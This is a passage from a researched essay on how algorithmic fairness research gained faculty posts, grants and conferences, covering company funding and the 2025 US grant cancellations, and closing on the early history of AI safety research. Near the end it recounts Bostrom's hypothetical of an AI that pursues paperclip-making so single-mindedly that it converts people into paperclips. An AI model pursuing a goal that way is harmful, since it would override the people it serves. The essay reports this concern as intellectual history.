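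Authors still publish in both general and specialised conferences. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) studied who works with whom, using papers from nine general conferences on AI and language processing and three specialised ones: FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure machine learning.

### Who publishes at FAccT

Laufer and colleagues labelled the 224 papers by subject and method, and a paper could have several labels. They classed 61% as science or engineering and 30% as humanities, social science or arts. About 11% involved philosophy and 10% law. Fairness was a topic in 69% of the papers, while accountability and transparency each appeared in 26%. Most of the fairness papers compared outcomes between groups, as ProPublica had done, and few dealt with whether the procedure behind a decision was fair.

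The conference has since broadened. Of the 325 papers accepted in 2026, the largest group, 115, dealt mainly with evaluation, and 78 dealt with how people experience and use AI systems. Only 32 were mainly about building or deploying systems. Law and policy accounted for 30 papers, or 9%. The number of legal papers has grown since the earlier study, but their share doesn't seem to have grown much, although the categories differ.

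Septiandri and colleagues looked at the people whose data the papers used, not at the authors. Of the 416 papers, 128 used data about people from identifiable countries. Of those 128, 84% used data only about people from Western countries, and 63% only about people from the United States. An earlier study found a Western share of 73% at CHI, the main conference on how people use computers. The free datasets explain part of this, since every paper that uses Adult Income or COMPAS uses data about Americans.

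### What participants thought it did badly

Laufer and colleagues also emailed a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers and got 60 replies. Because only 6.5% responded, the answers are better evidence of what kinds of complaints people had than of how many people shared them. None of the respondents called themselves conservative or libertarian. Laufer and colleagues were also on the left, and said they started the study partly because they thought the conference needed a wider range of topics, backgrounds and politics.

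Respondents thought the conference had exposed them to ideas from other disciplines, and rated it 3.95 out of 5 for this. They were less positive about how its mix of disciplines had affected peer review, which they rated 3.11. A philosopher and an engineer may disagree about what makes a good paper, and the conference still struggles with such disagreements. In 2025, reviewers reached no clear consensus on 150 papers, about a fifth of those they reviewed, so the chairs had to examine each of the 150 themselves.

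Several people complained that papers made small improvements to questionable technologies without asking whether anyone should use them, and that researchers rarely worked with the people these systems affected. Others objected to the conference's American assumptions or to the influence of technology companies. Respondents rated algorithm development highly for intellectual merit but much lower for its effect on the world. Features that made fairness easy to study in 2016, such as a tidy definition and a free dataset, probably encouraged this kind of work.

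Engineers had complaints too. One had heard people speak of engineers "with true disdain", and another asked whether members wanted to be "a community of people that complains about stuff". Some respondents worried that a separate conference would isolate people who care about values from the rest of computer science, which is close to what the strategic plan was meant to avoid. Others thought that junior researchers might be taking a risk by associating with FAccT, a serious worry for anyone who still needed a faculty post.

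## How did fairness researchers get faculty posts and doctoral students?

In 2020 four researchers at Cornell published a study of the software that employers use to screen job applicants. Jon Kleinberg had been a computer science professor there for more than twenty years, and Manish Raghavan was his doctoral student. Solon Barocas, who had a doctorate in media studies, and Karen Levy, who had one in sociology, were on the information science faculty. Barocas also worked for Microsoft Research.

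Kleinberg didn't need a new post to work on fairness. Raghavan needed a job when he graduated, and he now holds a joint post in business and computer science at MIT. Information schools study how people and organisations use technology, and they routinely hire social scientists such as Barocas and Levy, who would probably not have been chosen for a machine learning professorship. Law schools also hired fairness researchers, including Andrew Selbst, who had written with Barocas about discrimination law and became a professor at UCLA.

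### Professors who moved into fairness

The Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and basic science, pays established theorists to work on fairness. According to the foundation's *New Simons Collaboration Aims to Provide a Mathematical Language for Fairness* (2021), 13 principal investigators in theoretical computer science would share $2 million a year for four years from January 2021, and the foundation could extend the funding to seven years. Omer Reingold of Stanford directs the group, which includes Kleinberg, Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania and Katrina Ligett of the Hebrew University.

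Most of these professors had probably started working on fairness before the grant. Several had written the 2012 paper that defined fairness as treating similar people similarly, and Reingold described the group as people who had been "very active in this area". So the grant probably did more to keep them in the field, and to pay for their students, than to recruit them.

Reingold compared algorithmic fairness to cryptography in the 1980s, when researchers had done good work but still lacked many basic definitions. He also said theorists love impossibility results, such as Kleinberg's on risk scores.

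Roth's research shows how game theorists could work on fairness with tools they already had, without first becoming experts on discrimination. Suppose an algorithm recommends a 27 mg dose of a drug and gives a range of 20 to 35 mg that should contain the right dose 95% of the time. The range could contain the right dose for 95% of patients overall but miss it for everyone in some small group. Roth and his colleagues treated this problem as a game. A model makes predictions for one patient at a time, while an opponent who knows the right doses sends patients in whatever order will cause the largest errors. The solution to the game is the model's best strategy for learning from each patient.

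The foundation said it would judge the collaboration partly by whether more students and postdocs in theoretical computer science took up fairness. If the 13 investigators graduate students at the median rate for North American computing, they produce about six PhDs a year. That is nearly twice the output of the four security centres in 1997, although some of the investigators' students will write about other subjects.

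The money averages about $154,000 a year per investigator, close to the $150,000 that NSF's Cyber Trust programme planned for a typical small security grant in the 2000s. Inflation has made that sum worth less, but theorists don't need test networks or routers. The Simons Foundation's *The Theory of Algorithmic Fairness* lists an annual meeting for February 2027, so the collaboration has outlasted its first four years. Seven full years would bring the total to $14 million.

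### Jobs that didn't mention fairness

New PhDs in fairness could apply for general posts in machine learning, but few computer science posts were advertised specifically in fairness. An undated snapshot of computer science vacancies in AcademicJobsOnline's *Job Listings* shows one post under "Fairness in AI" and one under "Fairness, Accountability, Transparency, Ethics", and these may be the same post. It also shows fourteen posts open to all areas, six in artificial intelligence and four in cybersecurity. The snapshot is too small to measure demand.

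Larger surveys of advertisements don't separate fairness from other subjects. Wills gives security its own cluster but puts fairness, AI ethics and responsible AI in the same cluster as machine learning, which accounted for 21% of the posts advertised for 2024. Advertisements that mention ethics or social implications go into a group of miscellaneous computing topics, and those that mention equity or social justice go into an interdisciplinary group. Wills also leaves out posts in information schools.

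Fairness researchers entered universities quickly by taking general faculty posts, but this left the field with few posts of its own. Moritz Hardt, the first author of the 2016 paper on equal opportunity in lending, worked at Google when it appeared and later joined the computer science faculty at Berkeley. The Simons Foundation's *2023 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting* shows that he was at a Max Planck Institute in Germany by 2023. When someone like Hardt leaves, the department can fill the post with a robotics specialist. Computer security had the same problem at Purdue when Dorothy Denning left.

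### MIT's fifty posts

MIT set aside some posts for work that included fairness. In October 2018 it announced a new college of computing, with a $350 million gift from Stephen Schwarzman, head of the investment firm Blackstone. MIT (2018) described the whole project as a $1 billion commitment that would create 50 faculty posts, half in computer science and AI and half shared between the college and other departments.

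Departments submitted 29 proposals for the shared posts, and MIT's leaders turned them into six hiring areas. *Six strategic areas identified for shared faculty hiring in computing* (MIT, 2020) describes one area as the social, economic and ethical implications of computing. This area included the fairness of algorithms, market design, censorship, election campaigns and the future of work. The other areas included quantum computing and the health of the planet. Two of the five searches planned for 2020–21 were in the social and ethical area, one with the philosophy department and one with the Sloan School of Management.

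MIT chose to hire by area because 25 people would enlarge its faculty by only about 2%. According to the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Organizational Structure* (2020), the posts were unlikely to have much effect if departments treated them as separate hires, so the college planned to hire in groups of four or five.

Raghavan holds one of the shared posts, at Sloan, and Brian Hedden holds another, in philosophy. According to MIT SHASS's *MIT Schwarzman College of Computing welcomes 11 new faculty for 2025*, Hedden earned his PhD at MIT in 2012, worked at Oxford, Sydney and the Australian National University, and published a book on rationality and personal identity. He has also written about algorithmic fairness, legal standards of proof and political polarisation. Hedden's post was new, but his route into fairness was closer to Kleinberg's than to Raghavan's, since he was already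 an established philosopher with other interests.

Bailey Flanigan earned a PhD in computer science at Carnegie Mellon, did a postdoc at Harvard, and then became an assistant professor in MIT's political science department. She studies, among other things, how to select members of citizens' panels, and she spoke at the Simons collaboration's 2023 meeting. The arrangement probably helped her, since few political science departments would normally consider a computer scientist for a tenure-track post.

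Even with this much money, MIT hired slowly. It had filled 20 of the 25 shared posts by October 2025, seven years after it announced the college. MIT Schwarzman College of Computing (2024) reported a higher total for the whole college, with 10 new professors in addition to 40 it had already hired, but some of these 50 people had filled existing posts rather than new ones.

The shared posts also aren't permanently reserved for fairness. When someone leaves a post that the college provided, the college gets it back and must use it for another shared appointment. Under the 2020 plan, the replacement doesn't have to be in the same hiring area, so MIT could replace a philosopher who writes about fairness with a quantum physicist.

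### Who decides on tenure in a joint post?

A joint appointment gives a researcher two sets of colleagues, who may disagree about what good research is. Under MIT's 2020 plan, the university chooses a primary unit, normally the home department or school, before an untenured professor starts. A written agreement sets out the professor's duties and how the tenure review will work. It may also name senior people elsewhere in the field for reviewers to compare the candidate with.

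The secondary unit helps choose outside referees and joins the primary unit's discussion, and its head writes a letter for the file. The plan gives it no separate vote, and only the primary unit makes a recommendation. The case then goes to the council of the primary unit's school, which makes a single recommendation after hearing from the council of the secondary unit's school.

If MIT followed this plan, management professors would normally decide whether to recommend Raghavan for tenure, and political scientists would decide whether to recommend Flanigan, although both trained as computer scientists. MIT says later procedures have replaced the plan, so the details may have changed. MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Faculty Resources* refers staff to an internal website for the current procedures.

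Northeastern University's *Tenure and Promotion of Jointly Appointed Faculty* describes a slightly different system, in which the head of the secondary unit chooses a representative for the tenure committee, preferably someone who knows the candidate's subject. The representative must meet the same rank requirements as the other members and can take part only in that candidate's case. This gives an unusual candidate at least one reader who may understand the work, though that person can't do much if the rest of the committee is sceptical.

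A single recommendation is probably safer for the candidate than two, because either of two units could block tenure. But the candidate then has to publish where the primary unit wants, and a business school or political science department may care much more about journal articles than FAccT papers.

Joint professors can also end up with more administrative work. MIT wanted shared professors to teach courses useful to both units, but it expected to have to divide their committee work more often than their teaching. If a professor's interests no longer involved both units, the heads would take the matter to the two deans. MIT said in the plan that any resulting change to the post would not be a judgement on the quality of the professor's work, but an untenured professor might still be reluctant to rely on that.

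### Ethics courses and philosophy jobs

Universities also wanted to teach computing students about ethics. At Harvard, the computer scientist Barbara Grosz and the philosopher Alison Simmons started Embedded EthiCS in 2017. Philosophy postdocs and graduate students design ethics sessions for ordinary computer science courses, so a machine learning course might include a session on discrimination. MIT chose a similar approach. Its 2020 plan says separate ethics courses tend to become a "check the box" exercise and proposes putting the material into existing courses.

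This may be better teaching, but it creates fewer professorships than a compulsory ethics course would, because existing professors can share the work with temporary staff. In security, separate courses had created demand for professors. MIT's programme on the social and ethical responsibilities of computing had two associate deans and an advisory committee, but under the plan it wasn't one of the units that could share the 25 new professors.

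Philosophy departments began to advertise for people who could work on AI. Lassiter (2026), in *AI in the philosophy job market*, used an AI model to search for AI and related terms in advertisements on PhilJobs, the main site for academic philosophy jobs in the English-speaking world. The share of advertisements that mentioned these terms rose from about 1% in 2013 to 16% in 2025. Since 2017, more of the AI-related posts have been tenure-track than fixed-term, which suggests that departments see the subject as a long-term investment.

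The trend is clear, although the numbers are rough. Lassiter's checks suggest that about 11% of the advertisements he counted had little to do with AI, and that his search missed some that did. He puts the uncertainty in each year's count at 10–15%. His figures can't show how many of the posts were for fairness researchers, because his original search terms didn't include "algorithmic fairness" and an advertisement for someone who works on AI may be aimed at a philosopher of mind.

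The connection can be loose, as it was for a post at Rice University. The department advertised on the careers site of AAAI, the professional society for AI researchers, for an assistant professor to help lead its work on technology ethics and responsible AI. But applicants could specialise in anything, and the department particularly welcomed people who could help with epistemology and the philosophy of science. It asked for technology ethics only as an area of competence, which in philosophy means a subject someone can teach well without specialising in it.

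Leiter Reports' *The demand for philosophy of AI in job ads is as huge* (2026), a post on a widely read philosophy blog, reports that more than 20% of job advertisements mention AI and predicts many weak appointments because so few philosophers have real expertise in it. The post gives no evidence about the people departments have hired, but the worry is reasonable. When computer security grew quickly in the early 2000s, many of its academic specialists also lacked formal training in the field. Some presumably became good at it, and hiring only people with the right doctorate would have kept the field tiny.

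### Grants that came after the first conferences

The largest US grant programme specifically for fairness was a partnership between NSF and Amazon. Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021) reports that each planned to give about $10 million over three years. The first call for proposals, NSF 19-571, closed in June 2019, and NSF announced awards in 2020, 2021 and 2022. Amazon did not help choose the projects, but its funding raised questions about company influence.

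The 2021 round supported 11 projects. *CMU Researchers Win NSF-Amazon Fairness in AI Awards* (Spice, 2021) reports that three went to teams at Carnegie Mellon. In the 2022 round, 13 projects shared up to $9.5 million, or about $730,000 each. NSF lists work at Bowling Green State University on risk scores in juvenile courts, and at the University of Maryland on graduate admissions. Others dealt with speech recognition, medical care and auctions. These subjects were more practical than most of the Simons theorists' work.

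The rules favoured computer scientists. In the last round, NSF required the lead investigator to have expertise in computer science and asked for projects with "computational innovation". NSF encouraged sociologists and psychologists to join teams, but those without a computing background couldn't lead one. Someone like Levy could therefore get money for a doctoral student only by joining a project that a computer scientist led.

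Funding for fairness research reached people outside computer science. For example, award IIS-2040898 funded a New York University project on fairness in public-sector decisions, such as those in courts and housing. NYU's *National Science Foundation, Award IIS-2040898* puts the total at $1 million from February 2021 to January 2025, with $625,000 from NSF and $375,000 from an unrestricted Amazon gift. The lead investigator, Daniel Neill, held a post covering computer science, public service and urban analytics. Two of his three co-investigators worked in applied statistics and urban planning.

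A $1 million award split among four investigators over four years gives each $62,500 a year. A security PhD cost at least $250,000 by Spafford's 2009 estimate, or about $50,000 a year over five years. The award could therefore support roughly one doctoral student per investigator, with little left for anything else, and it would end before most of those students graduated. NSF's public list of awards understates the programme's size because the listed budgets leave out Amazon's share, as NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* explains.

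Foundations also supported a broader subject called public-interest technology, the use of technical skills for governments, charities and the public. In 2019 New America, a think tank, launched a network of 21 universities with backing from the Ford and Hewlett foundations. The network gives grants for work such as new courses and student projects. These grants don't pay for permanent professors, though a successful course might lead a dean to approve a post.

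All this money came too late to explain the field's rapid start. FAT* had met twice before the first NSF-Amazon deadline, and the Simons money started in 2021. Doctoral students who started on a 2020 award would have finished in about 2025. The first students must have depended on general machine learning grants, fellowships and teaching. The whole NSF-Amazon programme was smaller than Cyber Trust's $30 million budget for a single year.

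Dedicated grants probably mattered more for keeping people in the field. A professor who had written two papers on fairness could use a three-year award to make it the main subject of a student's thesis, and that student would be more likely to apply for jobs as a fairness researcher.

### How many fairness professors are there?

Nobody seems to have published a count of fairness professors or dissertations, but one can make rough counts from grants and individual universities.

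MIT's shared posts are the easiest to check. The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Shared Faculty* lists 13 people, and the university's announcement of its 2025 hires names three more, so 16 of the 20 can be identified. Raghavan and Hedden have both published on algorithmic fairness, and Flanigan is a third if closely related work counts. That makes two or three of the 16, or 13% or 19%.

This share is probably higher than at most universities, because MIT had unusually large funds and chose a hiring area that explicitly included fairness. The count could miss people, since it relies on short biographies and on papers already well known in the field, and it excludes the 25 posts in core computing. Still, it suggests that only a small part of a general expansion in computing reaches any one specialty. At the same rate, all 25 shared posts would produce three to five fairness professors.

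A rough estimate from grants is that between 35 and 110 professors nationwide had dedicated money for fairness research in the early 2020s. The NSF-Amazon rounds of 2021 and 2022 had 24 lead investigators and the Simons collaboration had 13 members, for a total of 37 people, or fewer if some had money from both sources. If every NSF-Amazon project had four investigators, as NYU's did, the total would be about 110.

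The lower figure leaves out co-investigators and the 2020 awards. The higher one is based on the assumption that a single large project was typical, and it may include people who contributed expertise in housing or medicine and never worked on fairness again. Both leave out nearly everyone in law, philosophy and information schools, and nearly everyone outside the United States. Even so, the range is similar to the 80 or so security professors whom Spafford counted at 23 universities in 2001, more than thirty years after the Pentagon's first task force on computer security.

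Another way to study how fairness students became professors would be to trace the people who wrote the first FAT* papers. The contents page of PMLR's *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018) lists 67 different authors for the 17 papers but doesn't identify the students among them. Their CVs would show how many of those students became professors, but that count would probably overstate the average fairness PhD's chances of doing so. These students had papers at a selective new conference just as departments were becoming interested in the field, and later graduates had to compete with many more people for similar jobs.

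Only two of the 67 authors, Michael Ekstrand and Sorelle Friedler, had more than one paper at the conference. Friedler was one of the field's most active early professors, but she taught at Haverford, which awards no PhDs, so she had no doctoral students of her own.

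## What slowed or weakened fairness research in universities?

Fairness research grew quickly partly because technology companies helped pay for it. Amazon paid for about half of NSF's fairness programme, and Google sponsored FAccT in each of its first three years. Purdue's security laboratory had also relied on companies, but those companies wanted to know about viruses and break-ins. A company that sells hiring software has less to gain from a paper showing that the software discriminates, since rejected applicants could use the paper in court.

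### How many professors took company money?

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, tried to measure this dependence. They listed the 267 tenure-track research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and searched their published CVs and websites for ties to 14 large technology companies. Any professor who had published at least one paper on AI ethics between January 2015 and April 2020 counted as working on the subject.

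| Group | Direct company funding | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All 267 professors | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| 135 who worked on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| 49 with an ethics paper | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The percentages leave out everyone whose funding the two researchers couldn't determine, including 16 of the 49 people with an ethics paper. The share with direct funding would be 39% if none of those 16 had taken company grants and 71% if all of them had.

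The 97% figure is the most likely to mislead because it includes anyone who ever had a company fellowship as a student, a summer internship or a consulting job. The 58% figure also covers a whole career, so it counts a professor who won one small award ten years ago the same as one whose laboratory would close without Google's money. The people who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have direct funding than AI professors in general. Company money was common in AI, and fairness researchers in computer science departments were mostly AI researchers.

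Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they can't generalise from four elite universities. They also say they can't prove that companies set out to influence anyone, and they base much of their argument on a comparison with the tobacco industry. Cigarette manufacturers funded a research council that by 1986 claimed to have spent more than $130 million on independent science. Most of the money went to subjects other than the health effects of smoking, and documents from lawsuits later exposed the companies' motives. No lawsuit has produced similar documents from technology companies. But a funder can affect research without planning to, because a professor who needs a grant will propose something the funder is likely to support.

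### The argument about FAccT

*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) argued that the field's main conference gave companies an unearned reputation for ethics. Companies were its main sponsors and paid for receptions, and at least nine members of its steering committee worked for technology firms. The paper argued that these ties helped keep research focused on data and models, and made the conference less welcoming to activists and people harmed by the technology.

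Their main example is a 2021 paper about Pymetrics, a company whose software scores job applicants on tasks similar to IQ questions. Researchers at Northeastern University tested the software against a US guideline on hiring and found that it met the standard. Under this guideline, each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. For example, if 50% of men pass a test, at least 40% of women should pass it.

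Pymetrics paid the Northeastern team that audited its software, and it also set the criteria for the audit. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. The lead researcher sat on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. Pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited". Young and colleagues doubted that the paper would have been published if the software had failed the audit.

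The Northeastern team disclosed all of these ties in the published paper and stated that Pymetrics had not altered the methods or results. The arrangement also let the team read source code that outsiders normally can't see. An audit without the company's help would have been more independent but would have shown less of the software. The worst fault was probably in the advertising. Reviewers may not have known about the money either, though, because they read submissions without the authors' names. FAccT introduced more detailed funding disclosures for 2022, which fixed part of the problem.

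### After Timnit Gebru left Google

In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, a co-founder of FAccT and co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, left the company after a dispute over a paper. The paper discussed the risks of large language models (programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of writing), including hidden biases and environmental harm. Google told her to withdraw it from a conference or remove her name. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored recent work, but FAccT's reviewers accepted it. In February 2021 Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, citing violations of its code of conduct.

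FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship the following month. The organisers said that keeping Google would not be "in the best interests of the community", according to VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship*. DeepMind, which had the same parent company, remained a sponsor. For 2022, the conference let its steering committee vote on each sponsor, but accepted a company unless a majority voted against it. The policy that followed a 2023 review by Barocas and Hildebrandt still allows corporate sponsorship, because the money makes it cheaper for people to attend.

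Few academics refused Google's money. Luke Stark, an assistant professor at Western University in Canada, turned down a $60,000 award in March 2021, according to KTVZ's *Google wants to give researchers money*, a CNN report. Google said he was the first person to decline any of the more than 6,500 research grants it had offered in 15 years. Stark said he could afford to refuse because his department had enough money.

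The affair gave young researchers a reason to prefer universities to companies, but there is little evidence of how many did. *What future for ethical AI after Google scientist firing?* (Asher-Schapiro, 2020) quotes a Berkeley graduate who had hoped to work at Google after a PhD and now had doubts. BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* reports that other Google researchers were interviewing elsewhere months later, but not how many wanted to become professors. Gebru set out to start an independent institute. MIT Sloan's *Ex-Google researcher* reports her complaints that universities had problems with gatekeeping and harassment and didn't reward long-term research.

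### Has company funding changed what researchers find?

In other sciences, industry funding has been linked to favourable conclusions. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites an analysis of nutrition research in which studies fully funded by industry were seven times as likely as independent ones to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions. No comparable result seems to exist for algorithmic fairness, and one would be hard to produce, because a theorem about false-positive rates usually doesn't help or hurt anyone in particular, the way a trial of a fizzy drink helps or hurts its manufacturer.

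The closest evidence comes from research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It found that 49% had at least one author with recent funding, employment or collaboration involving Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but only 20% of the papers revealed a tie. Ties were unusually common in studies of how people share misinformation and unusually rare in studies of how the platforms themselves work. Companies may well prefer the first subject because it puts more of the blame on users. But researchers who already studied users may have been more likely to apply for the companies' money, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't prove that funding redirected anyone's research.

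Some evidence points the other way. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) searched 10,772 papers from three large conferences held between 2015 and 2019, and found that papers from companies were no less likely than academic ones to use terms related to social impact. This is a weak test, since a company can mention society often without criticising its own products. The study also found that 15–20% of purely academic papers acknowledged support or other help from a company, and that only three papers in the whole collection had an explicit conflict-of-interest statement.

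Company funding may also help academics do more research. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites a 2005 study in which industry-funded academics published more than their colleagues, although companies may have chosen to fund academics who were already productive.

Company money probably made fairness research grow faster, but it also gave outsiders a reason to trust the research less. The money plausibly influenced which questions professors asked, though the evidence for this comes mainly from neighbouring fields. Nobody has shown that it made fairness papers wrong.

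### Credit for work between disciplines

Suppose a computer scientist, a lawyer and a sociologist write six FAccT papers together. A computer science department would count six papers at a selective conference, but a law school would want law review articles, and a sociology department might want a book. Only the computer scientist would have a strong case for tenure based on this work.

It is unclear how often this has kept someone from getting or keeping a post. The survey by Laufer and colleagues includes opinions about the FAccT conference, but these can't show how tenure committees vote. One participant objected to "over-curation" and wanted FAccT to accept everything that was new, correct and relevant. Another wanted it to go beyond the standards of particular disciplines.

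Few authors choose to keep their papers out of FAccT's proceedings, perhaps because most have employers who value conference papers. But the number would also be low if lawyers and sociologists had decided that the conference wasn't worth their time, even though the chairs had explicitly invited people from law, philosophy and the social sciences.

Funding rules added to the imbalance, since project leaders in the last NSF-Amazon round had to have expertise in computer science.

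Critics also complain that formal measures of fairness crowded out research on institutions. Abdalla and Abdalla write that the Vector Institute, an AI centre in Toronto, had some of the best-known fairness researchers but treated fairness as a purely mathematical problem. Young and her colleagues make a similar complaint about the Pymetrics audit, which tested one ratio. They thought it should also have examined whether such software helps workers or mainly protects employers from lawsuits.

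The pressures of an academic career could have produced this pattern even without company money. Mathematical work on fairness needs little more than a laptop and free data, while studying how a county's social workers use a risk score takes permission, interviews and perhaps a year of visits. An assistant professor who faces a tenure review in six years has an obvious reason to choose the mathematics. Formal methods had a similar advantage at the IEEE security symposium in the 1980s, when reviewers dismissed practical work.

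But FAccT has published social science and studies of real institutions since its first year, so "crowded out" is too strong. Without the mathematics, which computer science departments knew how to judge, the field would probably have had fewer professors of any kind.

### Grants cancelled in 2025

Fairness researchers often compare how software treats people of different races and sexes. These comparisons became a political liability in January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office and ordered federal agencies to stop funding work on diversity, equity and inclusion.

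A month later, Senator Ted Cruz published a list of more than 3,400 NSF awards he objected to, worth over $2.05 billion, according to NTD's *DOGE Says US National Science Foundation Canceling Over $325 Million*. The list didn't end any awards, but NSF began cancelling awards itself after announcing new priorities on 18 April. AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) reports over 1,700 cancelled awards by late May, and WTOP News' *Trump administration again suspends UC Berkeley research grants* (2026) reports nearly 2,000 a year later.

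Some of the cancelled projects were close to algorithmic fairness. IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* mentions a computer scientist who was studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information. *National Science Foundation Terminates* (Miller and Zimmer, 2025) reports that Casey Fiesler, an information science professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost a grant for teaching people about AI. NSF didn't explain why, but she suspected it was because the grant's summary contained the word "misinformation".

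Most of the awards NSF had cancelled by late May were outside computing. Its education directorate lost 800 and its social science directorate nearly 300, which leaves about 600 for the rest of NSF, including computing. Few dedicated fairness awards were also still running. NSF and Amazon had announced their last round in 2022, and New York University's $1 million award ended in January 2025, the month Trump took office. The lack of a successor to that programme may have hurt the field more than the cancellations did.

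Agencies chose many of the grants they cut by searching for terms such as "diversity" and "health equity", according to Higher Ed Dive's *Supreme Court declines Trump bid to revive DEI research funding cuts*. The agencies later confirmed in court documents that they had cut University of California grants that "expressed, or were presumed to express, viewpoints disfavored by the Administration". The searches were crude. CalMatters' *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to impose DEI policies* (2026) reports that, according to lawyers for the researchers, NSF had cancelled a project about leaf diversity and aquatic insects.

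The government also changed its language on AI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called on NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on managing AI risks. An executive order the same day required agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality". The administration was still concerned about bias in AI, but now mostly about political bias.

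### Which grants came back?

Whether researchers got their grants back depended heavily on where they worked. University of California researchers sued in June 2025, and within weeks Judge Rita Lin ordered agencies to restore their grants. NSF then suspended grants at UCLA, and Lin ruled in August that an indefinite suspension was the same as a termination. An appeals court upheld her original order in May 2026, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that November. Agencies had cut more than $900 million in grants to the university's researchers in the first seven months of 2025, and CalMatters reports that they restored almost all of those grants.

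Researchers elsewhere fared worse. The Guardian's *Judge allows Trump to cut more than 1bn* (2025) reports that another judge let NSF's terminations stand in a separate lawsuit by groups representing physics teachers, academics and graduate students. Northwestern University wouldn't submit its researchers' appeals, partly because NSF had said it would not consider any. The Daily Northwestern's *Stuck in limbo* (2025) reports that researchers there still could not continue their work in December 2025.

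In April 2026 NSF suspended at least 18 awards at Berkeley, including one that a court had already forced it to restore. The university said NSF had raised concerns about foreign funding, but a leader of the restored project said the project had never received any.

In July 2026 a federal judge in Boston barred agencies from cancelling existing grants just because the government's priorities had changed, in a case brought by 21 attorneys general and three governors. The states hadn't challenged past terminations, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Trump officials can't revoke grants due to new agency goals, judge rules*. Larson's *States win suit over Trump administration termination of grants* explains that agencies could still set new priorities before awarding new grants. The ruling therefore made existing fairness grants safer in the states that sued, but it didn't help researchers applying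 for new ones.

A court can restore a research group's funding, but the group may have lost people by then. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) describes a laboratory working on quantum education that had to lay off three researchers before they had started. At UCLA, a professor lost a potential graduate student to another project while a grant was suspended. The risk is similar in fairness research, where an award like New York University's would pay for about one doctoral student per investigator. A tenured professor can keep their job after losing such an award, but the student may have to change supervisors or leave.

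### Posts, topics and other countries

Some US states have restricted diversity programmes at public universities. A Texas law that took effect in January 2024 closed diversity offices and banned diversity statements in hiring, but it exempts teaching and research. Fairness research has continued at UT Austin, where in June 2026 the School of Information (2026) publicised its faculty's and students' work at FAccT, including research on how to build fairness into systems. One school's announcement doesn't show whether other departments have avoided hiring fairness researchers, or whether candidates have avoided Texas.

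Researchers had good reasons to rename their work. The head of the quantum education project thought NSF had cancelled it because the proposal discussed bringing in underrepresented groups, while quantum research was still a priority. A fairness researcher could conclude that it was safer to write "reliability" than "equity". NSF's *Updates on priorities* includes questions about whether applicants can still study groups defined by protected characteristics and whether they may withdraw proposals that don't match the new priorities.

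There is little direct evidence that many researchers renamed their work or changed topics. FAccT kept "fairness" in its name, though its 2026 call for papers describes its subject as "responsible, safe, ethical, and trustworthy computing". Evaluation was the largest topic that year, but that could be due to the spread of language models rather than to politics. Submissions also kept rising, which makes a collapse unlikely. But many authors work outside the United States, and many of the American papers probably came from students who had started before 2025.

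Other countries could keep some of the field going. In 2023 the United Kingdom's main public research funder committed £31 million to the Responsible AI UK programme. But the money supports much more than fairness, and the UK committed it before the American cuts, so it is weak evidence about whether foreign governments will replace the funding US researchers have lost.

Companies are the more likely substitute for lost federal grants, since they already fund many AI professors. Stark could turn down Google's $60,000 because his department had enough money, but a professor who has lost a federal grant and still has a student to pay would find it much harder to refuse.

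## How far has AI safety come along the same path?

AI safety began outside universities, and for about twenty years most professors who knew of it avoided it. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI and its risks, traces research on alignment (making AI systems act in accordance with human values) to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. A university hiring committee would have had trouble evaluating his writing, which included work on machines that might keep improving themselves until nobody could control them and a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. Many of today's leading researchers say the fan fiction helped bring them into the field.

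In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom described one of these worries in an academic paper. He imagined an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips and which pursues that goal so effectively that it turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Like Friedman and Nissenbaum's early paper on biased software, Bostrom's paper gave programmers nothing to build or test.

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion.

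Stuart Russell was harder to dismiss, because he had co-written the textbook most computer science students learned AI from. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Its main idea is that a machine should be uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour, instead of pursuing a goal fixed in advance. Researchers could express this idea mathematically and publish it at ordinary AI conferences. Russell already had tenure, so Berkeley didn't have to create a post for a new subject.

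### Safety research enters ordinary departments

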